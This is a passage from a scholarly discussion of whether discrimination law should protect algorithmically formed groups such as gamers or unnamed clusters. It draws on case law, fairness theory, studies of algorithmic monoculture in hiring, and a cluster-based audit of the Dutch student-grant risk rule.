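A rule that companies may use only traits that cause the outcome they are predicting would be too strict. A high creatinine level is a sign of kidney disease and does not cause it, yet the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) treat such test results as an ordinary part of assessing applicants for life and health insurance. Being a cause is also not enough to make a trait acceptable. Pregnancy causes medical costs, but the directive forbids insurers to charge women more because of them.

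### Relevance as a reason for listing and as a defence

Legislators and judges consider a trait's relevance when they decide whether to protect it. If the trait hardly ever affects how well people do a job or whether they repay a loan, that is a reason to protect it. This reasoning supported protecting sex in *Frontiero*, while the relevance of intellectual disability counted against protecting it in *Cleburne*.

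In an individual case, relevance can also be a defence. Suppose a company requires its warehouse workers to be at least 175 cm tall. This excludes far more women than men, so a woman who sues can show a disadvantage linked to sex. The company then has to justify the rule. Under Title VII, it must show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. EU law has a proportionality test, which the European Commission summarises as a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means.

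A company that rejects gamers for warehouse jobs does not need evidence that they are worse at the work, unless someone can link the rejections to a ground listed in discrimination law. It might need evidence that tall people are better at the work if it prefers them, because height is linked to sex. Public bodies have less freedom, because they have a general duty not to act irrationally or arbitrarily.

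### Accurate statistics in *Manhart* and *Test-Achats*

A company that openly treats people differently on a listed ground, such as sex, may not be able to defend itself by proving that the ground predicts something. In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the city's water and power department ran a pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department required them to contribute 14.84% more than comparable men.

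The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women live longer than men on average but held that requiring women to make higher pension contributions violated Title VII. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify disqualifying someone it does not fit. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, so they would have taken home less pay throughout their careers without drawing a pension for longer.

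The department argued that it was charging for longevity, not for sex. The court replied that sex was the only factor the department had used to calculate the difference in contributions, and that Title VII contains no defence based on what a group costs. The court was also not persuaded that equal contributions would be unfair to men, because insurance always makes better risks subsidise worse ones. For example, unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones.

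Chief Justice Warren Burger's dissent contains the best argument for the department. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but nobody can know in advance when she will die, so the average for her group may be the best evidence available. The same is true of much of what lenders and employers want to predict. The majority answered that Congress had already decided against classifying workers by sex, regardless of the statistics. That answer works only for characteristics the statute lists, so it does not apply to groups such as gamers.

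The EU case concerned private insurance. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states make exceptions if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it. Advocate General Kokott advised the court to strike the exception down (*Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, 2010). She pointed out that work, diet, drugs and family circumstances strongly affect how long people live. Insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" for these factors because it is easier to record, and in her view neither convenience nor cost could justify this. She added that insurers could not use skin colour to set premiums for skin cancer risk either, even though that link is plausibly causal.

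In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the court reached the result she had advised, but for a narrower reason. The directive treats men and women as comparable for insurance, so an exception with no end date would defeat its aim. The exception became invalid on 21 December 2012. The European Commission concluded that insurers could still use age and disability, and that occupational pension schemes could still pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justified this.

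These cases show that predictive relevance does not entitle a company to use a listed ground, but they do not establish a general right to be judged as an individual. Even Kokott accepted that insurers usually have to assess people by group, and she objected to the particular group.

### Irrational choices by private companies

Companies are also largely free to use traits that predict nothing. Wachter quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that people owe each other no general duty to be rational, and so "our irrationality as such wrongs nobody". An employer could hire only people who like puns, and rejected applicants would have no discrimination claim unless the rule also disadvantaged a protected group.

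Discrimination can also be rational. The legal scholar Larry Alexander has argued that a discriminator's reasons may well be relevant to what he wants to achieve. Gardner's example is an employer who gives in to racist customers, which may be cowardly but is not irrational. The law condemns this employer even if he has judged his customers correctly, but it generally does nothing about an employer who irrationally hires only people who like puns. Irrationality therefore cannot be what makes discrimination unlawful.

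There may still be other objections to arbitrary rules. Wachter reports that Tarunabh Khaitan and Sandy Steel accept that there may be a moral duty, though not a legal one, to avoid criteria such as eye colour, and that others worry about one arbitrary rule spreading across many companies. A legal duty to choose on merit would be hard to apply because scholars doubt that a neutral measure of merit exists.

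### Whether AI makes everything relevant

Wachter thinks relevance should play no part in defining the scope of discrimination law, because "AI can make everything relevant". Her example is a model that finds a correlation between liking the colour green and being a desirable borrower. If such a correlation were enough to permit using a new group, companies could use any group they wanted.

This is a strong argument against relying on predictive relevance, although "everything" is an exaggeration. If a company tests 1,000 traits that have no connection to repayment, about 50 should look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Most of these would not predict repayment among new borrowers. Other correlations would persist, and with enough data a company can detect even very weak ones.

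The argument does not undermine the other two kinds of relevance. Even if borrowers who like green keep repaying more reliably, it does not follow that liking green helps anyone repay or is an acceptable reason to prefer them. Wachter's own marks of a good criterion include a proven or intuitive connection with the decision and compliance with social norms. Her example is better read as a reason to require more than prediction, rather than to give up on relevance.

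Her argument about which traits the law should list is stronger. Gaming might predict who will do well as a drone pilot but not who will pay the rent. Since most traits are relevant to some decisions and irrelevant to many others, irrelevance in general is a poor guide to which ones to list. It makes more sense to judge relevance separately for each decision, which is how the defence works.

### Gamers who default slightly more often

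In an invented example, a lender has records of 100,000 borrowers. Of the 20,000 gamers, 6% defaulted, compared with 5% of the 80,000 others. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, as a comparison with its standard error shows:

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 × (1/20,000 + 1/80,000)) ≈ 0.176 percentage points

gap ÷ standard error = 1 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 5.7

Here 0.052 is the default rate across all borrowers. Statisticians usually call a gap significant at about two standard errors, so this one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

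The lender then divides the borrowers by income.

| Defaults | Low income | Higher income | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers | 800 of 10,000 (8%) | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 1,200 of 20,000 (6%) |
| Others | 1,600 of 20,000 (8%) | 2,400 of 60,000 (4%) | 4,000 of 80,000 (5%) |

At each level of income, gamers default exactly as often as everyone else. They default more often overall only because half of them have low incomes, compared with a quarter of the others. Gaming is a substitute criterion here, as sex was for Belgian insurers.

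The table doesn't rule out that gaming causes some defaults by lowering people's income, since some might earn less because they play all night. But a lender that already knows a borrower's income would learn nothing more about her risk of default from her game purchases.

If the lender ignored income and priced loans by gaming alone, its predictions of 6% for gamers and 5% for everyone else would be correct on average. It would still overcharge the 10,000 gamers with higher incomes, whose true rate is 4%, and undercharge the 20,000 low-income borrowers who do not play, whose true rate is 8%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports a general version of this problem. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that a fair risk score has to match the actual rate in each relevant group. Hu objects that a score can do this for one pair of groups, but that unless it is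 perfectly accurate, it will fail for some of the other groups that the same people belong to.

Pricing by income instead would give gamers an average predicted risk of 6% and the others 5%, without the lender knowing who plays games. This satisfies another proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Eva's, that each group's average score should match its actual rate. But this kind of accuracy does not determine whether a practice is legitimate. The encyclopedia notes that airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers pose a higher risk than others, and that many people consider this the fair approach.

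Using income would not make the outcomes equal either. If the lender refused everyone with a low income, it would accept 50% of the gamers and 75% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.67. An auditor who compared only outcomes would flag the gap between gamers and others, even though the lender had ignored gaming. The gamers' real complaint would be about how the lender treats people with low incomes.

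### A test for auditors

When a cluster has poor outcomes, an auditor should check whether membership in it still improves predictions on new data once the model includes legitimate factors. If it does, the auditor should also check whether the remaining link between membership and the predicted outcome is an acceptable reason for the decision.

1. Choose the legitimate factors, such as income and existing debt, before looking at the results.
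2. Train one model on those factors alone and another on the same factors plus membership of the cluster.
3. Compare their predictions for people whose records neither model has seen.

One common measure is log loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what actually happens:

log loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual outcome)

If new borrowers resemble those in the example, the expected figures are as follows.

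| Information the model uses | Log loss |
|---|---|
| None (5.2% for everyone) | 0.20436 |
| Gaming | 0.20421 |
| Income | 0.20119 |
| Income and gaming | 0.20119 |

Income improves the predictions about twenty times as much as gaming does, and gaming adds nothing once income is included. A lender that knows borrowers' incomes would therefore not predict any better by penalising gamers.

In real data, the lender may record income only in broad bands. Gamers may then be poorer than others within each band, and gaming will seem to add information when it is only standing in for income. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake by accepting too many factors as legitimate. If these include hours spent on a games console, the label "gamer" will add nothing, because the model already has the same information in another form. The auditor also learns little from the comparison about people the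 lender has always refused.

Suppose gaming still predicts default among people with the same income because some gamers run up debts on in-game purchases. The lender could measure those debts directly, which would avoid penalizing gamers who do not have them. The European Commission made a similar distinction for factors correlated with sex, allowing insurers to use them if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Car insurers may charge more for a large engine even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but they may not base prices on the driver's size or weight.

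The nameless cluster can pass only half of this test. An auditor can use a list of its members to check whether membership predicts default, but nobody can judge whether what the members have in common is an acceptable reason without knowing what it is. A bare correlation may be good enough for choosing which advertisement to show someone, but it is much harder to defend as the reason for refusing a loan, since the person refused can neither understand nor dispute it.

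### The right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a legal duty that resembles this test. They place it in data protection law, so a gamer could rely on it without linking gaming to a listed ground. It would cover inferences that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, and also predictions and opinions that are hard to verify but play a part in important decisions. A prediction that someone will default on a loan is of the latter kind. Before using such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain

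- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
- why the inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose, and
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The company would also have to disclose counterintuitive links, such as judging creditworthiness by how people click. It would not explicitly have to show that considering game purchases as well as income improves its predictions. But Wachter and Mittelstadt want any damage to privacy to be proportionate to the benefit of using the data, and the lender in the example would gain nothing from data on game purchases once it knew borrowers' incomes.

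People could also contest an inference afterwards. A borrower could correct a record that wrongly lists her as a gamer. She could not prove that she will repay a loan over the next five years, but she could argue that her purchases are irrelevant or that the lender overlooked her income. The lender would not have to change its conclusion. In this respect the proposal is weaker than discrimination law, which lets a court reject a company's justification.

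Germany once had similar rules for credit scoring. From 2010, companies had to use scientifically sound methods and data relevant to the prediction, and could not base a prediction solely on someone's address. These rules were no longer in force when Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote. Introducing the new right across the EU would depart from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which had held that data protection law is not meant to guarantee accurate decisions.

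One objection is that replacing a convenient cluster with the factor behind it may be expensive, even though a lender that trains models anyway can compare two of them cheaply. Kokott conceded that people's habits and economic circumstances are harder to record and check than their sex. She gave this difficulty no weight against the ban on sex discrimination, but it should count for more when no such ban applies. Verifying incomes could also mean asking borrowers for more personal data, which is awkward for a right that is supposed to protect privacy.

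Companies could also object that the duty restricts their freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU Charter protects, or exposes their trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right must be balanced against these interests. They would let companies experiment before using a model at scale, and they reject giving people control over how companies build models. Explaining a refusal is a much smaller burden than being required to lend, and it seems reasonable for loans and jobs.

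The duty would apply only to companies that draw inferences about people. A lender that chose its borrowers by lottery would not have to justify its choices under this right, even though a lottery result has even less to do with loan repayment than gaming does. The proposal is therefore compatible with Gardner's view that irrationality does not in itself wrong anyone.

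## Historical disadvantage and social salience

The two remaining criteria for a protected ground, historical disadvantage and social salience, concern unfavourable treatment that is widespread and long-lasting. An employer who hires only people who like puns does little damage, because the people he rejects can apply elsewhere. Women and ethnic minorities had no such alternative, because for generations employers, landlords, banks and officials treated them in much the same way.

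### Disadvantage that need not be old

Patrick Shin's version of the first criterion is mainly historical. According to Wachter, Shin thinks the listed groups share no trait, only a history of serious injustice and of other people's prejudice. This explains the existing lists well, but it excludes groups whose disadvantage is recent, including any cluster that a new model penalises.

Tarunabh Khaitan's condition of group disadvantage looks forward. A ground such as race divides people into groups, and at least one of these must be significantly more likely than another to suffer a certain kind of disadvantage. Foran quotes Khaitan's definition, under which the disadvantage must be

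- abiding, meaning likely to show itself over a certain length of time,
- pervasive, meaning not normally limited to one area of life, and
- substantial, meaning more than an inconvenience.

The disadvantage can be material, political or social. It need not be anyone's fault and could come from biology or a natural disaster. The trait only has to correlate with the disadvantage. Past disadvantage matters mostly as evidence of probable future disadvantage. Khaitan would protect people whom others find unattractive, but not people with a particular eye colour.

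The legal scholar Iyiola Solanke proposes ten questions about stigma, reproduced by Wachter, for deciding which groups the law should protect. The first four cover whether a mark means anything in itself, whether society uses it as a label, how old and embedded the label is, and whether people can wish it away. The next three cover whether the label carries a stereotype, whether the stereotype makes people seem less human or provokes a wish to punish them, and how much power those people have. The last three concern discrimination, exclusion and blocked access to key resources. Solanke's approach could add overweight or tattooed people to the protected groups, and she accepts that a stigma can fade, as it has for divorce. The approach leaves a lot to judgment. For example, Solanke thinks that society does not stigmatise smokers severely enough for them to need protection, and that war criminals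 deserve their stigma.

According to Sangiuliano's summary of Sophia Moreau's account, a subordinated group has less power than others, and people take its complaints less seriously. Others also censure its members and attach unflattering stereotypes to them. Ordinary arrangements suit the dominant group so well that everyone else's needs look abnormal, as when public washrooms are designed as if everybody were plainly a man or a woman.

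Moreau thinks discrimination can also wrong people by denying them something they need in order to be, and be seen as, equal members of society. Wachter reports, however, that in Moreau's view, withholding such goods from a random set of people with nothing in common would be wrong but would not be discrimination in the legal sense. On this view, a cluster whose members cannot get jobs or loans has not necessarily been discriminated against in that sense.

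Foran rejects disadvantage as a condition for protection. He imagines a Northern Ireland as tense as it was at the height of the Troubles, but where Catholics and Protestants are equally successful and equally likely to suffer discrimination. Religion should surely be protected there, yet it would fail Khaitan's test. Foran also asks why the law protects men and white people if it exists to narrow gaps between groups. Khaitan answers that the law has to be seen to be even-handed.

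The Northern Irish example is persuasive about which grounds a statute should list, but it matters less for choosing which groups to audit. An auditor who compared outcomes in the example's imaginary country would find no gap between Catholics and Protestants, no matter how much the two groups hated each other.

### Groups that other people notice

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Foran quotes, calls a group socially salient if being seen as a member affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life. Groups differ in how much membership matters in a given setting and in how many settings it matters. Sex ranks high on both measures, while the first letter of a surname matters in a school register and almost nowhere else. Lippert-Rasmussen sets no threshold for salience and admits that the boundary is fuzzy.

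A socially salient group can be a favoured one. Sangiuliano points out that a salience criterion is therefore symmetrical, covering men as well as women, whereas a criterion of group disadvantage covers only women. Scholars disagree about whether members must know that they belong to the group. On Wachter's reading, Lippert-Rasmussen requires this. Khaitan does not, and he observes that the law protects older and disabled people whether or not they feel solidarity with each other.

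Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that refusing to hire people with green eyes could be as bad as discrimination, although he would not call it that. He thinks such quirks seldom do serious harm because they are rare. Foran replies that losing a job over one's hair colour is a serious loss even if it happens only once. Quirks may also become common when software makes the decision, because a vendor that sells one screening model to a hundred employers can give all of them the same quirk.

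Benjamin Eidelson, another philosopher, drops the requirement of salience. He defines discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person because of some property, which could be a favourite colour. He considers it wrong when it is disrespectful, for example when the decision-maker gives a person's interests less weight than they deserve. The property need not matter to society, so a gamer or a slow scroller could be wronged just as a woman could.

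Eidelson's test helps unlisted groups less than it seems to, because it depends on how someone deliberated, and a lender may have no idea that its model groups people by how they scroll. Failing to check could show a lack of respect for applicants, but that complaint would apply equally to everyone the lender assesses. In the master's thesis *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, Sahlgren (2020) applies a modified version of Eidelson's theory to algorithms and concludes that disadvantaging groups without a salient trait may not be objectionable. Sahlgren also concludes that algorithmic discrimination may in some cases be morally neutral if it stays secret, and admits that this is striking. This second conclusion would be a poor principle for auditors, because people in groups nobody knows about are the least able to complain.

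Legislators have protected at least one group with little salience. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. People with a gene variant that raises their risk of cancer look like anyone else, may not know they have it, and have not traditionally faced stigma. Wachter, who takes this example from Eidelson, cites Lippert-Rasmussen for the opposing view that such a group should not have protection.

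The Act is a useful precedent for clusters because it shows that a legislature can protect a group before it becomes visible or has a long history of exclusion. But the Act bans the use of genetic test results, which an employer can recognise and leave out of a decision. No legislature could have written a similar ban for the nameless cluster, because there is no description of it to put in the law.

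Foran keeps salience but gives it a moral content. He proposes two conditions, which he considers both necessary and sufficient for a personal characteristic to be a protected ground:

- It is generally morally irrelevant, so that it should not affect how successful someone's life is.
- It is socially salient in the sense that "inequality-laden attitudes" about it are widespread. These are attitudes, conscious or not, that fail to treat some people as moral equals.

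Murderers are salient but don't meet the irrelevance condition. Supporters of a football team normally don't meet the salience condition, though Foran makes an exception for Glasgow. He wants judges to settle borderline cases with sociological evidence about prejudice. This standard is hard for a cluster to meet. Even if a model rejected users of a default browser for every job in the country, they would not meet it unless people also looked down on them.

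### The four clusters under both criteria

| Cluster | Disadvantage across areas of life | Social salience | Do members know they belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | Plausible | High | Yes |
| Gamers | No good evidence | Moderate, in a few settings | Mostly |
| Users of a default browser | No evidence | None | They could find out |
| Nameless cluster | Unknown | None | No |

Single parents plausibly meet both criteria. One adult has to earn the money and look after the children, so trouble in one area easily leads to trouble in another. Irregular shifts are hard to accept without childcare, and the resulting low income makes it harder to rent a home or borrow. These difficulties can last until the children grow up, which should be long enough to count as abiding. Work schedules designed for people with somebody else at home during the school holidays are a good example of the arrangements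 Moreau describes. Single parents are also easy to recognise, and the stereotypes about them are old and often moralising. An auditor would still want figures for the relevant country, because benefits and childcare vary widely between countries.

The early questions in Solanke's checklist support protecting gamers, but the later ones weigh against it. "Gamer" is a social label that carries a stereotype of being lazy or antisocial. But there is no good evidence that gamers as a group have trouble getting jobs, homes or medical care, and the claim about Chinese social credit, even if true, concerns a single system. Being a gamer also has limited social salience, since it might matter to a date but a landlord or a police officer will seldom know about it. Wachter accepts that the law could come to protect gamers if new harms became pervasive and persisted.

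Hardly anyone knows which browser a stranger uses, let alone treats people differently because of it. If people who keep the default browser turned out to be poorer or less healthy than others, the most likely explanation would be another trait, such as age, which is already a protected ground in many laws.

The nameless cluster does not fit the form of Khaitan's test, which compares groups within the same ground, such as Black and white people within race. No obvious ground contains both this cluster and a comparable one, so an auditor could compare its members only with everyone else. The members also cannot know that they belong to a disadvantaged group. If three lenders refuse a woman, she will probably blame her income or bad luck, and she has no way to find the others in the cluster. US courts ask whether a group is politically powerless, but they have in mind people who could at least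 try to organise.

Wachter doubts that stigma can exist when neither society nor the person knows about the trait in question. That seems right, but people can still be disadvantaged without knowing the cause. If the nameless cluster kept losing out on jobs, loans and homes for years, its disadvantage would be abiding, pervasive and substantial, even if nobody had ever thought ill of its members.

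### When many companies share a rule

Wachter thinks algorithmic groups are unlikely to acquire lasting disadvantage, because membership does not "travel" with people through life as gender identity or ability does. A lender might refuse someone a loan because of a cluster that then disappears. This is plausible for a cluster that a single lender builds from its own data, but less so for a label that many companies can buy. Wachter cites a 2014 report by the US Federal Trade Commission on data brokers, whose interest categories included "dog owner" and "Heavy Facebook User". If enough lenders, landlords and employers bought the label "gamer" and counted it against people, gamers would become disadvantaged as a group.

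In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman explain why scale could change the moral position.

1. An isolated arbitrary decision, such as rejecting an applicant over purple shoelaces, is not normally a moral concern.
2. If many decision-makers use the same algorithm, it can arbitrarily exclude the same person from a broad range of opportunities. Hellman's summary of the article adds that different algorithms can do this too if they rely on the same data.
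3. Exclusion on that scale is a serious harm, so it needs a justification even though each decision alone did not.

The argument applies even when the excluded people do not form a recognisable group, so it covers both a nameless cluster and a single person whom every model happens to reject. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes the same danger as a bottleneck. When everyone who controls access to jobs looks for the same features, people without those features can be shut out of many jobs at once.

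A shared model also makes it easier to say who is responsible. Some theories hold that discrimination is wrong because of its cumulative effect on a group. Sangiuliano reports the objection that each employer's contribution to that effect may be too small to matter. If one vendor's model makes the decision for a hundred employers, the vendor's contribution is not small.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple formula for how often people would be shut out by chance. Suppose each of *n* companies interviews its top quarter of applicants, and the companies rank people at random and independently of each other:

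share of applicants whom nobody interviews = (1 − 0.25)ⁿ

With 10 companies this is 5.6%, and with 20 it is 0.3%. If all the companies used the same ranking, it would be 75% however many there were.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the worry about exclusion, citing Toups and colleagues (2023) among other work that raises it. They reply that who gets a job matters, not who gets an interview. If the number of jobs is fixed, they argue, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without a job as a variety of algorithms would. The runner-up at one company can be the first choice at the next, because the winner is no longer available.

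In one example, three candidates apply to two companies that each hire one person. If the companies share an algorithm, it could rank the candidates in six ways, and candidate C comes last and gets no job in two of them. If they use separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C gets no job in 12. If all rankings are equally likely, C's chance of being jobless is one in three either way.

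Hedden and Raghavan draw on a model of the job market from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023). Peng and Garg also found some advantages when companies share an algorithm. More applicants got their first choice, and the number of applications each person submitted mattered less, which could help a single parent who has no time to apply for fifty jobs. But companies tended to select applicants who suited them less well.

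The reply works well for one round of hiring, but Khaitan's test depends on what happens to people over time and across different parts of their lives. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 places, five times over. If every round uses the same ranking, the same ten people lose all five times. If each round uses a new random ranking, a given person's chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Both methods produce fifty losses, but only the shared ranking concentrates them on the same ten people, whose disadvantage is then abiding and, if the rounds concern jobs, loans and homes, pervasive.

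The reply also suits loans less well than jobs, because lenders can lend to everyone who scores above a threshold and don't have a fixed number of loans to hand out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if thresholds stay fixed, a person has a better chance when companies use different algorithms. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when companies share an algorithm, because outcomes then depend directly on a single ranking. They report that Creel's preferred remedy is for individual companies to introduce some randomness into their decisions.

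### Evidence of repeated rejection

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the same people are rejected repeatedly. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that had job applicants play short computer games to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics trained its models to distinguish an employer's current staff from random people in its database by how they played. On average, the models advised against 41.8% of applications. The researchers counted these applications as rejected because employers received far too many to read them all.

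Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% every time. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate, the expected figure would be

0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.016%

or about one person in 6,000. This is only a rough benchmark, because some positions are more selective than others, but the team's own analysis also found more repeated rejection than chance would explain. It looked different in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. There, the assumption that companies decide independently predicted the rate of repeated rejection very accurately.

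Some of the repeated rejections were automatic. More than one company used each of 42 models, so a rejection at one guaranteed a rejection at any other using the same model. pymetrics also kept people's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache could have the same result count against them at several employers.

When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, at least one model recommended each applicant. But people do not apply everywhere. Under more realistic assumptions, applicants would each have to apply to 25 positions for fewer than 0.1% of them to be rejected everywhere they applied. If the decisions were independent, 10 applications would be enough.

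People who keep failing these tests because of how they play them could well form one or more unlisted groups. However, the published results cover only hiring. They concern individuals and racial groups, so they do not show that the people rejected everywhere have anything in common.

Language models may produce more repeated rejection than this. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from different companies, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to make it useful. For each of 76 occupations, they wrote ten tasks in which a model had to choose between two invented applicants. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest each combination of Black or white, male or female, and younger or older. With 20 trials of each variant, each model made 121,600 decisions.

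The share of applicants excluded by every model was 5.6% for the base versions and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. If ten coin tosses decided instead, about 0.1% of applicants would lose every toss. After post-training, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's race, sex and age. Most of this inequality came from age, because post-training made the models less likely to choose older applicants.

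Bone and colleagues think the models agree more after post-training largely because they give more weight to skills, degree subjects and other qualifications. Some of the excluded applicants may therefore have been a worse match for the job. People with the wrong degree are an unlisted group that loses everywhere in this experiment, but an employer could often defend rejecting them because the degree is relevant to the job. The only traits the experiment deliberately varied were race, sex and age, so it was not designed to find unlisted groups that lose for no good reason.

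*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found somewhat more exclusion when all companies used models from the same developer, or all used the latest models, than when they picked models at random. That analysis does not account for how well people fit the jobs or for the limit of one job per person.

A cluster could fare badly in hiring, lending and insurance if companies built their tools for all three on the same underlying model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested part of this idea by examining whether sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) makes the same people fare badly across tasks. The results were mixed and depended heavily on how the developer adapted the model.

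None of these studies shows a stable unlisted group that models reject across several areas of life. Showing that would require linking the same people's applications for jobs, loans and homes, finding something that people rejected for all three have in common, and checking that the pattern persists a year later. Employers, lenders and landlords normally keep these records separately, so an auditor working for any one of them would not see the pattern even if it existed.

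## How auditors search for disadvantaged clusters

An auditor who has only one employer's or lender's records can still search them for groups that do badly. The auditor looks for features that people with bad outcomes share, whereas New York's hiring audits start with a list of groups and calculate a rate for each. The search can reveal a group that nobody thought to list, but it can also pick out people who did badly only by chance.

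### Hierarchical bias-aware clustering

In 2021, Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published hierarchical bias-aware clustering, a method for finding users whom recommendation systems serve badly. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues added statistical tests to the method and applied it to a government fraud check.

1. The auditor chooses an outcome metric, such as 1 for each person the tool rejects and 0 for each person it selects.
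2. The auditor sets aside part of the data, for example 20%, for testing.
3. Everyone in the remaining data starts in a single cluster.
4. The algorithm takes the cluster in which the metric varies most and splits it into two, putting people with similar features together.
5. It keeps the split if both parts have at least a minimum number of members. Otherwise the cluster stays whole.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5, trying each cluster once, until no further split is possible.
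7. The auditor assigns each person in the set-aside data to the cluster with the nearest centre. A statistical test then compares each cluster's average with that of everyone else, and a correction allows for the number of clusters.

The algorithm measures variation by the standard deviation. If a tool rejects a share *p* of a cluster, this is

standard deviation = √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

Variation in outcomes within a cluster is highest when the tool rejects half the cluster, and zero when it rejects everyone or no one. The algorithm therefore keeps dividing clusters with mixed outcomes and leaves uniform ones alone.

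The metric determines which cluster to split, but where to split it depends only on how similar people's features are. Suppose a lender records fifty features, including game purchases. A split could easily follow age and income, leaving gamers spread evenly across the clusters. The auditor would then find no difference between clusters even if the lender penalised gamers heavily.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

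Dutch students could get a grant for living away from their parents, and some claimed it for an address where they did not live. From 2012 to 2023 the national education agency, DUO, used a simple rule to help choose whom to investigate:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students at the lowest levels of vocational education. Students got more points the closer they lived to their parents and, generally, the younger they were. Some students over 20 got as many as 30 extra points, depending on their age when they registered a separate address. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. For example, a 19-year-old living 5 to 10 km from her parents got 65 points for distance and age, so her final score was 52 if she was at university and 78 if she was at the lowest vocational levels.

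More than 350,000 students received a score. The rule did not mention ethnicity, but in 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background (those who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was). It announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues found three clusters among 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out 34,050 whose risk was unknown, for example because DUO did not know how far they lived from their parents. Their metric was whether the rule marked a student as high risk. They could not use actual cheating as the metric because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the students in the two years they studied.

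| Cluster | Students | Marked high risk | Estimated non-European migration background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living near their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |

All three clusters differed significantly from the rest in the set-aside data, but with 42,920 students in the test, even a small gap was statistically significant. The rule marked 18.9% of cluster 2 as high risk, compared with 20.8% of everyone else. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in a million tries, but a gap of that size hardly matters in practice. The rule marked 49.5% of cluster 3 as high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else, which is a gap that clearly matters.

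The same method gave similar results for 38,976 students from 2019, most of whom were in vocational education. It found two clusters. In the first, the rule marked 46% of students as high risk, and an estimated 36% had a non-European migration background. In the second, these figures were 17% and 14%.

The clustering used education, age and distance, the same three characteristics as the rule, so the clusters unsurprisingly had different risk scores. Anyone with DUO's table of points could have seen that vocational students living near their parents would score highest. Clustering is more useful when an auditor can see a tool's decisions but not its rule, or when the rule is too complicated to read.

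The clusters also contained no information about ethnicity, which European privacy law makes hard to collect. The team therefore estimated the share of students with a migration background in each cluster, using figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for combinations of education, age and distance. Discrimination law does not list cluster 3's vocational students who live near home as a group, but the estimates made the cluster evidence of indirect discrimination by ethnicity. Because the clusters need this kind of interpretation, Holstege and colleagues describe them as a starting point for human experts.

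The share of students with a high-risk score differed more between clusters than between students with and without a non-European migration background. If the rule marked these two groups equally often within each cluster, the percentages in the table imply that it marked about 28% of students with such a background and 18% of the others. The real gap may have been wider, since the rule may also have marked the two groups at different rates within clusters. In cluster 3, half the students got a high-risk score, though an estimated 59% had no non-European migration background.

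The 50% figure also depends on the minimum cluster size. The team tried minimums of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students and kept the one that separated the clusters best. A much smaller minimum could have isolated vocational students aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents. They all scored at least 110, so the high-risk share in that cluster would have been 100%.

### Why no audit can cover every possible group

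If an auditor may divide people up in any way, some group will always have the worst possible outcome. When a tool selects some applicants and rejects others, for example, the rejected applicants form such a group.

1. *R* is a set of applicants, so an audit of every possible group includes it.
2. The selection rate of *R* is 0%.
3. The people the tool selects are also a possible group, and their selection rate is 100%.
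4. The impact ratio of *R* is therefore 0 ÷ 100% = 0.

Any tool that gives applicants different results would fail this audit, even a perfectly accurate tool or a fair lottery, so an employer would learn nothing from a failure.

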